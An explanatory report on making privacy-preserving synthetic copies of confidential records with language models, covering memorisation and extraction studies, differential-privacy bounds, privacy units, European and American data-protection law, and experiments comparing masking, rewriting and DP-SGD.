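# Synthetic data from private records with language models: privacy gains and utility loss in specialised domains

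## Memorisation, synthetic copies and differential privacy

Synthetic text is text that a language model writes to stand in for real documents. Hospitals, banks, law firms and social services are interested in it because their documents are valuable but confidential. A model trained on a hospital's notes will handle such notes better, but it may later reproduce parts of them word for word to someone with no right to read them. Under the proposed approach, one model would turn the confidential records into synthetic ones, and everyone else would work with those. The value of this approach depends on how much information about real people remains in the synthetic records and how much of the real records' usefulness they keep.

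### Fine-tuning and memorisation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it, and generates text by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large amount of mostly public text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller collection, which adapts the model to a task or field and can improve its performance there. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The model's first-choice diagnosis was correct for 54.8% of unseen patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning.

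Both rounds of training raise the probability that the model gives to the training text, and a model that memorised what follows every passage in the collection would do this perfectly. Memorisation is a model's retention of details that belong to particular training records, as opposed to patterns that many records share. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives a testable definition. A string is extractable if some opening text makes it the model's most likely continuation, and "k-eidetic memorised" if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. The number of documents matters because nobody minds a model knowing a city's postcode, which appears in thousands of them, while a private telephone number may appear in only one.

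Carlini and colleagues then attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public training data. They generated large amounts of text with it, picked out 1,800 passages that the model predicted suspiciously well, and asked OpenAI to check them. The training data contained 604 of them. Outside news stories, 46 named individual people, and 32 held contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. A small average gap between how well a model predicts its training text and unseen text can hide a few passages that the model has memorised, so GPT-2's small gap was not the reassurance many people had taken it to be.

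Recent studies measure more precisely when models memorise their fine-tuning data. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million short sequences at a time, then supplied the first 50 tokens of each and counted how often the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on emails from the energy company Enron. In one model family, the rate rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 with each doubling of model size, depending on the text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found no consistent effect of size, but they tested for short sensitive details instead of 50-token passages and stopped training when predictions on held-out text were best.

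Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also describe how memorisation arises. A model first learns what the records have in common, then fits what is peculiar to each if training continues. In one of their experiments, the model read invented job applications and had to produce a "portal number", which an unstated rule derived from details in the file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to find, the model could improve only by memorising which number went with which applicant's name. Memorisation was also heavier in small training sets, and for rare, difficult cases in an otherwise easy collection.

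Stopping training early prevents much of the memorisation, but it helps least with rare details that are hard to predict. There is also no clear point at which to stop, because in the Yale experiment memorisation was rising by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Repetition increases memorisation because every copy of a record pushes the model's parameters in the same direction again. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as a sequence with one. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect in fine-tuning. They planted the same 50 secrets (email addresses and telephone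 numbers) in the training data of a two-billion-parameter model at different frequencies, then prompted the model with the words leading up to each. It completed none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. The number of copies needed varies considerably between models. In a companion experiment, one model of about half the size revealed almost none of the secrets at ten copies, and another revealed 64%.

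Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, worked with 26,306 German discharge summaries and found that the frequency of a name explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. Frequency probably predicts extraction better for planted secrets because a planted secret always follows exactly the same words, whereas a surname in a hospital archive appears in many different sentences. A data holder should therefore treat a high count as a warning but not assume that a rare name is safe. Szep and colleagues also showed that a model can memorise names that appear only in its input and that it never has to produce.

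### Why deleting names is not enough

Names, dates and addresses can be stripped from records before training, as under the "Safe Harbor" rule in American health-privacy law. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that this rule was designed for tables of categorical data. It removes explicit identifiers but ignores the correlations between a person's identity and the rest of a note. A rare disease, an unusual job and a small town can together identify one person even without a name.

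Li and colleagues deliberately left the identifiers in the Yale records, and their fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 of them, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names. Cleaning would have caught most of these. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details that the standard definition of an identifier does not cover, including histories of substance use, family relationships and treatments.

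Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested the cleaned text itself. Their hypothetical attacker knows three paraphrased facts about a patient and searches the cleaned records for the best match. Even after a commercial tool had removed the identifiers, the match gave away 74% of the information in the original record. Some of that is unavoidable, since a medical record needs its medical content to be useful, and the test used patients described in licensing-exam questions rather than real ones. But it shows that an attacker can find the right record with little outside knowledge.

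Removing identifiers from a corpus does not make it safer to train on if the sensitive information is not an identifier. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, mixed 5,000 artificial patient records with planted ones that each listed a drug with an invented name. The scrubbing tool left these names in because drug names are not classed as identifiers. Models trained on the scrubbed records leaked the drug names about as readily as those trained on the originals.

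### From private corpus to downstream model

The synthetic-data approach has four parts. The private corpus is the original collection of sensitive records. The generator is a language model that uses the corpus to write artificial records, which form the synthetic copy. The downstream model trains on this copy to perform a task, such as suggesting diagnoses or answering questions. The institution holding the corpus keeps it private and releases only the synthetic copy or only the downstream model. Methods differ in how the generator uses the private records. It may paraphrase them one at a time, train on them and then write new ones, or use them to guide its choices without training on them.

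A synthetic copy is meant to preserve patterns in the private records without reproducing details about individuals. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, make this measurable by counting the records that contain a piece of information. They treat information found in hundreds of independent records as knowledge about the population, which a good copy should preserve, but they do not expect a private method to recover a fact found in only one record. Suppose several hundred notes mention that a certain blood-pressure drug causes a dry cough, and one mentions that a particular schoolteacher began coughing in the week of her divorce. The copy should include patients who cough on that drug, but not the schoolteacher.

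A synthetic copy is not automatically free of real people's information. The generator is a language model and can memorise its training records, and the downstream model can then memorise whatever the generator reproduces. GovTech's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a guide from the Singapore government's technology agency, warns that the "synthetic" label "alone does not guarantee privacy". When Xin and colleagues ran their attack on text from a GPT-2 generator trained on the private records without formal protection, they could still recover 48% of the information. That is better than 74%, and it overstates the leak because the count includes claims that would be true of many similar patients. Even so, the synthetic text was far from free of information about real people.

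### Differential privacy

Attacks such as these can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, since the next attacker may be cleverer. Differential privacy offers a guarantee of another kind: a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a procedure. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of neighbouring corpora D and D′ and every set of outputs S:

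Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is a randomised procedure, such as "train a generator on these records and publish what it writes". D and D′ are two corpora that are identical except that one lacks a single record. The data holder decides whether a "record" means one note or all of one patient's notes, and this choice has large consequences. S is any set of possible outputs, such as all synthetic copies that mention the coughing schoolteacher. Pr is probability over the random choices inside M; the records are fixed. The number e is about 2.718. D and D′ can be swapped in the formula, so the limit applies whether the record is added or removed.

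The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers are stricter. With ε and δ both at zero the output could not depend on any one record at all, and would therefore tell nobody anything about the corpus. Since ε sits in an exponent, its size is easy to misjudge. Take an output that would have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing if a patient's record were absent, and ignore δ for the moment:

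| ε | e^ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows if the record is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | about 1 in 335 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | no limit (the bound is above 1) |

The patient's presence barely matters at ε = 1 but may matter a great deal at ε = 8, although the bound still excludes something. At ε = 100 the bound excludes almost nothing that anyone would worry about. Researchers still use budgets this large. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 for their main comparison and went up to 64, and Liu and colleagues went up to 100.

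Their reason is that the bound is a worst case, and actual leakage can be far below it. Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted secrets from models with privacy budgets of 3, 5 or 8, even with fifty copies of a secret, though the formal guarantee covered only one copy at a time. They tried a limited set of attacks, so the result is evidence only about those attacks and does not tighten the guarantee.

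The other number, δ, is an allowance for failure. A procedure that publishes the entire corpus with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. So δ has to be tiny, and the usual advice is to keep it well below one divided by the number of records. Noor and colleagues set δ at 10^-5 for a training set of roughly 83,000 examples, which is only just below the 1.2 × 10^-5 that this division gives.

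Training methods satisfy differential privacy by adding noise. DP-SGD, the most common one for language models, limits how much each example can influence a training step, then adds noise to the combined update. The model can still learn a pattern that hundreds of records share, because their small contributions add up, but the noise must be large enough to mask a detail found in only one record. This comes close to separating the patterns in the data from the people it describes, except that the noise masks rare details whether they are a patient's secrets or useful medical knowledge.

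Post-processing is the property that makes differential privacy practical for synthetic data. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the records, is private under the same ε and δ. To prove this, let g be the further computation, T any set of its possible results, and S the set of outputs of M that g maps into T. Then "g(M(D)) lands in T" and "M(D) lands in S" are the same event, so the inequality for S is also the inequality for T. If g makes random choices of its own, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

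An institution can thus use its privacy budget once, to train the generator. It can then sample ten thousand synthetic records or ten million, correct their spelling, hand them to a contractor and train any number of downstream models without using more of the budget. The original privacy bound also holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The condition about not going back to the real records is easy to break by accident. Staff break it if they compare synthetic records with real ones and delete those that look too similar. A team also breaks it if it trains ten generators and keeps the one that scores best on genuine notes. Each such step needs its own share of the privacy budget, and in the simplest accounting the shares add up, so two releases at ε = 4 use a total of ε = 8. Post-processing also cannot make a method private if its first step was not. One-to-one paraphrasing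 uses every record directly and adds no calibrated noise, and Zhao and colleagues state that their rewriting methods carry no formal guarantee.

### What makes a domain specialised

Much of the early testing of private synthetic text used material such as film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from complaint. Liu and colleagues point out that a modern model can do this without training on any private records, so the synthetic copy has little to add. In a specialised domain, by contrast, the generator starts with little relevant knowledge, because the vocabulary is rare and public text covers the facts thinly. There are also few records, so each one has more influence on the generator, and each fact is repeated less often, which makes it harder to learn through the noise added for privacy. Errors are more serious than a wrong actor's name in a film review, because a synthetic pathology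 report that pairs a tumour with the wrong treatment may teach a downstream model to do the same.

Records from the same profession can differ in how specialised they are. A corpus of routine visits for high blood pressure is only mildly specialised in this sense, because textbooks and websites cover the subject widely. One of the collections that Szep and colleagues used, 2,553 German reports on tumours of bone and soft tissue, is specialised in every respect. Small size and difficulty are also the conditions under which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the most memorisation, so the corpora that most need protection tend to have the least data to spare for it.

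Researchers have repeatedly found that synthetic copies of specialised corpora are less useful than those of everyday text. The loss tends to be greatest when the method gives a formal privacy guarantee and the task depends more on particular facts than on general style.

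## Deciding what must be protected, and from whom

Stricter privacy usually makes synthetic data less useful, so an institution should decide what it is protecting, and from whom, before it picks a method. How well a method protects people depends largely on who will see the text and how many of the original records belong to the same person. A privacy budget of ε = 1, for example, can protect one patient strongly and another in the same corpus hardly at all.

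### Four exposures

Patients' information can leak at four points. The hospital's staff and contractors see the raw records while preparing them. If the generator runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever text the hospital sends. The recipients of the synthetic copy can read and search it. Anyone with access to a downstream model can try to extract its training data.

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the synthetic copy and from the downstream model. It doesn't restrict staff access or protect text sent to an outside company. If a hospital had such a company train its generator at ε = 1, the published copy would be well protected, but the company would still have received every note in full. To avoid this, the hospital has to run the model on its own machines or send out only text it would be willing to publish.

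Nobody can recall a published copy of a dataset or model, and attackers can keep searching it for years as new information becomes available. A model behind a query interface is easier to control because its owner can log queries and switch it off, but its parameters may still leak. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, states that an assessment of a model should also consider someone with direct access to it.

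Attackers also differ in what they already know. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals among the people who might identify someone. If a record describes a schoolteacher who began coughing in the week of her divorce, her colleagues would recognise her, but a stranger would learn very little. The colleagues are a risk only if they can get hold of the text. In one of the guidelines' examples, a research institute keeps a table of patient data under tight security and concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to see it, even after a leak. A hospital cannot conclude this if it publishes its text on the web, where people who know the patients can read it.

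### The privacy unit

The privacy unit is what the data holder chooses to count as one record. Counting each note separately is convenient, but many patients have more than one note.

Take a patient with 20 notes in a corpus with a per-note guarantee of ε = 0.5, which sounds strict. Let D₀ be the full corpus, D₁ the corpus without one of the patient's notes, and so on down to D₂₀, which has none of them. The guarantee applies to each step, so the steps can be chained:

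Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.5 · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^0.5 · (e^0.5 · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

and, after 20 steps,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^10 · Pr[M(D₂₀) ∈ S] + (1 + e^0.5 + e^1 + … + e^9.5) · δ

The patient's guarantee is therefore only ε = 10, which allows an output to become 22,000 times as likely because of that patient's notes. The allowance for failure, δ, grows even faster. The sum in the last line equals (e^10 − 1)/(e^0.5 − 1), or about 34,000, so a per-note δ of 10^-5 becomes 0.34 for the patient, which makes the guarantee useless. Bringing the patient's δ back to 10^-5 would require a per-note δ of about 3 × 10^-10.

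Patients with the longest files, who are often the sickest, get the weakest protection. If their notes repeat the same details, the model is also more likely to memorise those details. To give the patient with 20 notes a patient-level ε of 0.5, the hospital would have to cut the per-note ε to 0.025 or use a procedure that limits the combined influence of each patient's notes. Either option usually means adding more noise or using fewer notes from each patient.

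Making the person the unit does not protect details about them that appear in other people's records. A daughter's notes may describe her mother's cancer, and removing the mother's file would leave that description in place. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, make a similar point about text from the open internet, where one person's details are scattered over many documents. There a single document may be the only workable unit, and the guarantee then applies to the document rather than the person. A social-services file often covers a whole household, so the household is a safer unit than the person named on the file.

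### What a budget allows an attacker to do

Differential privacy most directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's records were in the corpus. If the corpus comes from an addiction clinic, membership alone reveals that the person was a patient there.

Whatever method the attacker uses, there is some set S of outputs that leads to the answer "yes". If the person's records were in the corpus, the chance of a correct "yes" is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate. If they were not, the chance of a mistaken "yes" is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

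true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The false-positive rate matters because most people an attacker might check were never in the corpus. Suppose a blackmailer tests all 100,000 residents of a city, 100 of whom attended the clinic. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the blackmailer would wrongly identify about ten people as patients. At ε = 1, the true-positive rate is at most about 0.03%, so the blackmailer should expect to find none of the 100 patients. At ε = 8, it can reach about 30%, which might give the blackmailer a list of 40 names, 30 of them correct.

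The table leaves out δ. Its last column uses the formula (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), which Kulynych and colleagues cite for the best possible accuracy when half the people tested were in the corpus.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% | Highest accuracy on an even mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.016% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73% |
| 8 | 30% | 99.97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

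The patient with 20 notes moves from the first row to the last when the unit changes from the note to the person.

Data-protection guidelines usually talk about other risks. Re-identification means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. Attribute inference means working out something unknown about a person, such as HIV status, and reconstruction means recovering the record itself, exactly or approximately. Kulynych and colleagues showed that a single formula limits all of these:

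attack success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output. The function f describes the algorithm's privacy by giving, for any false-positive rate, a lower bound on the share of members that any membership test must miss. The formula holds against an attacker who knows the algorithm and every record but one, and has some prior idea of what the missing record contains.

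To see why the formula works, suppose the algorithm ran without the target's record. Its output would not help the attacker, who would succeed no more often than the baseline. Including the record may raise the attacker's success rate, but only as far as f allows, because otherwise the attack could be used as a better membership test than f permits. If we know only a single pair (ε, δ) for the algorithm, the formula limits the success rate to at most e^ε × baseline + δ, which is the earlier inequality with the baseline in place of the false-positive rate.

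The improvement comes from using f to combine the range of (ε, δ) pairs that every private algorithm satisfies, instead of relying on one pair. The state-level data from the 2020 US census have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. Under a standard analysis, an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An older refined method puts the maximum at 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues put it at 52. All three figures describe the same release, so a large ε on its own is a poor summary of risk.

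Calculating the privacy risk more exactly also reduces the noise needed. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, allowing the chance of reconstructing a record to rise by no more than 15 percentage points. The model reached 52% accuracy with the noise required by the older analysis, and 70% with the noise required by theirs.

The choice of baseline can make a release look much safer than it is. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the census data add less than 0.001 points to an attacker's success. But an attacker who always answers "no disease" is right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that identified everyone with the disease would add only 0.01 points. The calculated figure is correct, but it doesn't show that people with the disease are protected. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically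 low baseline can turn the calculation into "privacy theater". They contrast a marketer, who knows only how common HIV is, with a journalist who has looked up a particular patient's background. For a model or dataset open to the public, they suggest using the worst case over all baselines.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Making a synthetic copy from real records falls under the GDPR even if the copy is anonymous. *Guidelines 02/2026* treat anonymising data as a use of personal data that needs its own legal basis, plus one of the special exemptions if the data concern health. A hospital can usually rely on its existing basis if the anonymising is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy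 Metrics* (2025) treats the status of the finished copy as a separate question, which depends on how well the generation process has reduced the risks.

Whether text counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned a European banking authority that had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte. The court held that coded data need not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person", since the recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. It also held that the authority's duty to tell people where their data would go depended on whether the authority itself could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could.

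According to the EDPB, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf, such as an outside model provider, must assess whether the data are personal from the hospital's perspective. If the hospital can tell whose notes they are, the notes are personal data for the provider too, even without names. A research institute that receives similar notes for its own independent purposes can assess them from its own perspective.

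The draft guidelines set out three criteria for the synthetic copy. No combination of details should fit only one real person, nobody should be able to link the text to other data about the same person, and the text should not support any specific and meaningful inference about anyone in the original records. Text that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous, while text that fails any of them needs further analysis. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be "insignificant" for every person in the data. One recognisable schoolteacher can therefore bring an entire copy under the GDPR, unless the institution separates her record from the rest.

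The guidelines' test for inference is close to differential privacy. A footnote describes removing everything about one man, John Smith, from the original data and running the anonymising process again. If an inference about him can be made just as well from the new output, it comes from knowledge of the population and does not count as a failure of anonymisation. Under this test, it would be harmless to learn from a synthetic copy that a blood-pressure drug causes coughing and then guess that a neighbour on that drug may cough. Because the test removes all of a person's data, a per-person guarantee is much better evidence of passing it than a per-note one. However, the footnote does not specify an ε, and no court or regulator cited here has said what value would be enough.

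The generator and the downstream model need their own assessment. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from its parameters, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, which regulators should decide case by case. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so a downstream model trained on a truly anonymous copy would seem to fall outside it. This gives institutions a strong reason to make sure the copy is anonymous.

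How often synthetic data will count as anonymous is a matter of judgement. In *Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare*, Vallevik, Befring and colleagues (2025) combined a legal analysis with simulated attacks on synthetic data they had generated. They concluded that such data are likely to be anonymous, depending on the circumstances, but that the law is unclear about how much risk is acceptable. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an interview from SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, Vallevik and a colleague, Serena Elizabeth Marshall, recommend judging risk by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort.

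The EDPB is warier about motivation because it is hard to prove and can change. It also notes that people sometimes identify others by accident. It does accept that the data's value to an attacker matters when weighed against the cost of an attack. A cautious institution should not rely on the claim that nobody would try to identify people in the data. It should also repeat the assessment periodically, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and quicker, and anonymous data can become personal again.

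Some of these rules may still change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation on the guidelines. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor objected that the new wording would increase legal uncertainty, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The EU's AI Act groups synthetic data with anonymised data but does not specify how private synthetic data must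 be, as *Synthetic Data and Health Privacy* (2025) points out.

### American health-privacy rules

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. An outside model provider that receives identifiable notes from a hospital must sign a contract accepting duties under HIPAA. HIPAA's Privacy Rule allows the hospital to create de-identified information from its records, and the rule does not apply to that information.

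There are two ways to qualify. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a qualified person concludes and documents that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small".

The HIPAA Privacy Rule has no separate category for synthetic text. Its Safe Harbor method, which lists identifiers to remove, suits synthetic text badly because a paraphrased note with an invented name could satisfy the list and still describe a real patient's unusual history. Expert determination fits better because the expert can consider the privacy budget, the privacy unit and the results of leak tests. But it requires a "very small" risk of identification, which the rule doesn't define numerically, so a hospital that chooses ε = 8 has to persuade its expert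 that this is strict enough.

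## Rewriting records one at a time

The simplest way to make a synthetic copy of a corpus is to give a language model one record, ask for an altered version, and repeat for every record. A hospital doesn't need to train a model, and each synthetic record keeps much of the original's content. But each one comes from a single patient's record, so that patient's privacy depends entirely on what the model changes.

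There are four common levels of rewriting. Masking replaces identifiers with labels, and surrogate replacement replaces them with realistic invented ones. In plain paraphrase, a language model rewords the whole record but keeps its facts. Privacy-aware rewriting also instructs the model to replace rare or identifying details with plausible invented ones. The table shows how each might change an invented note.

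| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Margaret Doyle, born 14 March 1979, of 12 Mill Lane, Ashford, teaches at the village primary school. High blood pressure and Fabry disease. Takes ramipril and migalastat. Dry cough since 3 May, the week of her divorce. |
| Masking | NAME, born DATE, of ADDRESS, teaches at the village primary school. High blood pressure and Fabry disease. Takes ramipril and migalastat. Dry cough since DATE, the week of her divorce. |
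| Surrogates | Helen Marsh, born 2 June 1981, of 40 Station Road, Denton, teaches at the village primary school. High blood pressure and Fabry disease. Takes ramipril and migalastat. Dry cough since 9 July, the week of her divorce. |
| Plain paraphrase | Margaret Doyle (born 14 March 1979; 12 Mill Lane, Ashford) is a village schoolteacher with hypertension and Fabry disease, treated with ramipril and migalastat. She developed a dry cough on 3 May, in the week she divorced. |
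| Privacy-aware rewriting | Helen Marsh, born 2 June 1981, of 40 Station Road, Denton, works in an office. High blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Takes ramipril and metformin. Dry cough since 9 July, shortly after she moved house. |

The patient's neighbours could still recognise her after masking, because few villages have a divorced schoolteacher with a rare inherited disease. Replacing her identifiers with surrogates leaves the same problem. Plain paraphrase reveals even more because it keeps her name, so a hospital would also have to mask the result before publishing it. Privacy-aware rewriting hides her identity, but it also removes Fabry disease and the drug that treats it from the record.

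### Masking and surrogates

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is an example of a masking tool. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital can use it without sending records anywhere. It reads a passage in a single pass and marks each token as ordinary text or one of eight kinds of identifier: names, postal addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for diagnoses, drugs, jobs or family events.

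OpenAI (2026) found that the filter caught 98% of the tokens labelled as identifiers on a general benchmark, and 94% of the tokens it flagged were correct. On a collection of artificial medical consultations and legal questions, it caught 80%, and only 41% of the tokens it flagged were correct. Some of that drop comes from the labels, which mark only details about the person asking the question. After further training on a tenth of the collection's training examples, both figures rose to 96%. A hospital should therefore label some of its own notes and adapt the filter before relying on it.

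The filter also depends heavily on cues in the surrounding words. In tests on short English sentences, it caught 89% of private dates when a phrase before the date showed what it was, but 22% when the date stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. Masking can also remove too much. In a sample email that OpenAI published with the tool, the filter masked the date of a product launch along with the sender's name. Removing dates from a clinical note could hide whether a symptom began before or after a treatment.

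Surrogates help protect the identifiers that a filter misses. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (Zhao and Field, 2025) draws on an older idea from medical de-identification called "hiding in plain sight". A real name left in a masked corpus stands out, but it looks like any other name when surrounded by thousands of invented ones. This works against a stranger browsing the text, but not against someone who searches for a name they already know.

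A general-purpose language model can remove a wider range of details than a filter with eight categories, though unreliably. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.4 million artificial private documents and used some of them to test how well models remove specified details. Some instructions were to delete a detail, and others were to make it vaguer, for example by changing "March 3rd" to "early March". GPT-5 succeeded fully on 70% of ordinary documents and 13% of hard ones. A model with four billion parameters, trained specifically for the task, succeeded on 72.5% and 12.4%. The models were told what to remove, whereas a privacy-aware rewriter must also work out which details are identifying.

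### Comparing rewriting with other protections

Zhao and colleagues published a direct comparison of these methods in October 2026. Their private corpus was 5,000 records from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. Each record contained a name, address, social security number and date of birth, followed by lists of medical problems and drugs.

The researchers added 100 canaries, which are invented records planted to see whether they leak. Each canary had the demographic details, problems and drugs of an ordinary record, but a new identity and one extra drug with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib". The researchers split the canaries into five groups of 20, and each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. Canaries therefore made up 2,340 of the 7,340 training records, a far higher share of repeated, unusual records than any hospital would have.

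They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and the larger gpt-oss-20b, under the following conditions:

- direct fine-tuning on the records as they stood;
- masking with Privacy Filter before training;
- DP-SGD at ε = 8;
- Goldfish, a method that leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective, so that the model has no direct incentive to learn whole passages;
- plain and privacy-aware rewriting, by either GPT-5.5 or the small Qwen3.5-4B.

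All four measures used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. To test privacy, the researchers gave the model a canary record up to the made-up drug and measured how well it predicted the drug's name. They also asked the model directly which drug, beginning with a given letter, the invented patient took. To test capability, they measured how well the model predicted complete unseen records and the last drug in an unseen record.

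Direct fine-tuning produced the most capable models, but they leaked heavily. Goldfish preserved most of the capability but gave little protection, and masking gave almost none. DP-SGD gave the strongest protection, but its models were less capable than those from most other methods. Rewriting came in between. For both models, the privacy-aware instruction gave better privacy and capability than plain paraphrase, and scored only slightly worse than direct fine-tuning on the capability measures.

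The researchers also ranked each planted drug name against 6,300 similar made-up names that were not in the training data. If the model gives the real one rank r, its exposure is

E = log₂(6,301) − log₂(r)

Exposure is 12.62 bits when the planted name comes first, and averages about 1.44 bits when the ranking is random.

| Method | Planted name ranked first, Qwen | Planted name ranked first, gpt-oss | Mean exposure, Qwen (bits) | Mean exposure, gpt-oss (bits) |
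| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct fine-tuning | 86% | 73% | 12.22 | 10.98 |
| Masking | 87% | 68% | 12.16 | 10.76 |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% | 10.38 | 8.90 |
| Plain paraphrase by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% | 7.85 | 4.91 |
| Plain paraphrase by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% | 6.86 | 4.46 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% | 6.94 | 4.03 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% | 2.21 | 1.71 |
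| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 1.49 | 1.39 |

After direct fine-tuning, the Qwen model completed a canary record with the planted name 16% of the time if the canary had appeared once, and 99% of the time if it had appeared 64 times. With masking, the rates ranged from 7% to 94%. With DP-SGD, the probability stayed below one in 100 billion however often the canary appeared, as it did for a model that had never seen the records. The formal guarantee does not ensure this result. At ε = 8 per record, extending the guarantee to 64 copies gives ε = 512, which places no useful limit on the probability.

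Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 protected the typical canary equally well, but not every canary. Among the 20 canaries with 16 copies, the Qwen model produced one drug name in 0.5% of attempts and the next most exposed canary in about one in 100 billion. An average is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the patient for whom the rewriting failed.

Repeated records also give the rewriter more chances to fail, because it processes each copy separately. Suppose it leaves in a rare detail in 1% of attempts, independently each time. The detail then has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of surviving in at least one of 64 copies. The same risk applies to a patient with many similar notes.

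### Stronger rewriters and extra effort

Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better, especially when given the privacy-aware instruction. Each successive GPT-5 version left less private information for the downstream model to leak. Capability improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 but not consistently across all versions. Letting the rewriter reason before answering usually helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help more. Summarising each record and then expanding the summary had no consistent benefit.

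GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so a hospital using it to rewrite notes would have to send OpenAI every original. Qwen3.5-4B can run on the hospital's own machines, but with the same privacy-aware instruction, 24% of the planted names still ranked first in the Qwen test after its rewriting, compared with 5% after GPT-5.5's. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that special training could narrow that gap, although nobody has tested their model on these canaries.

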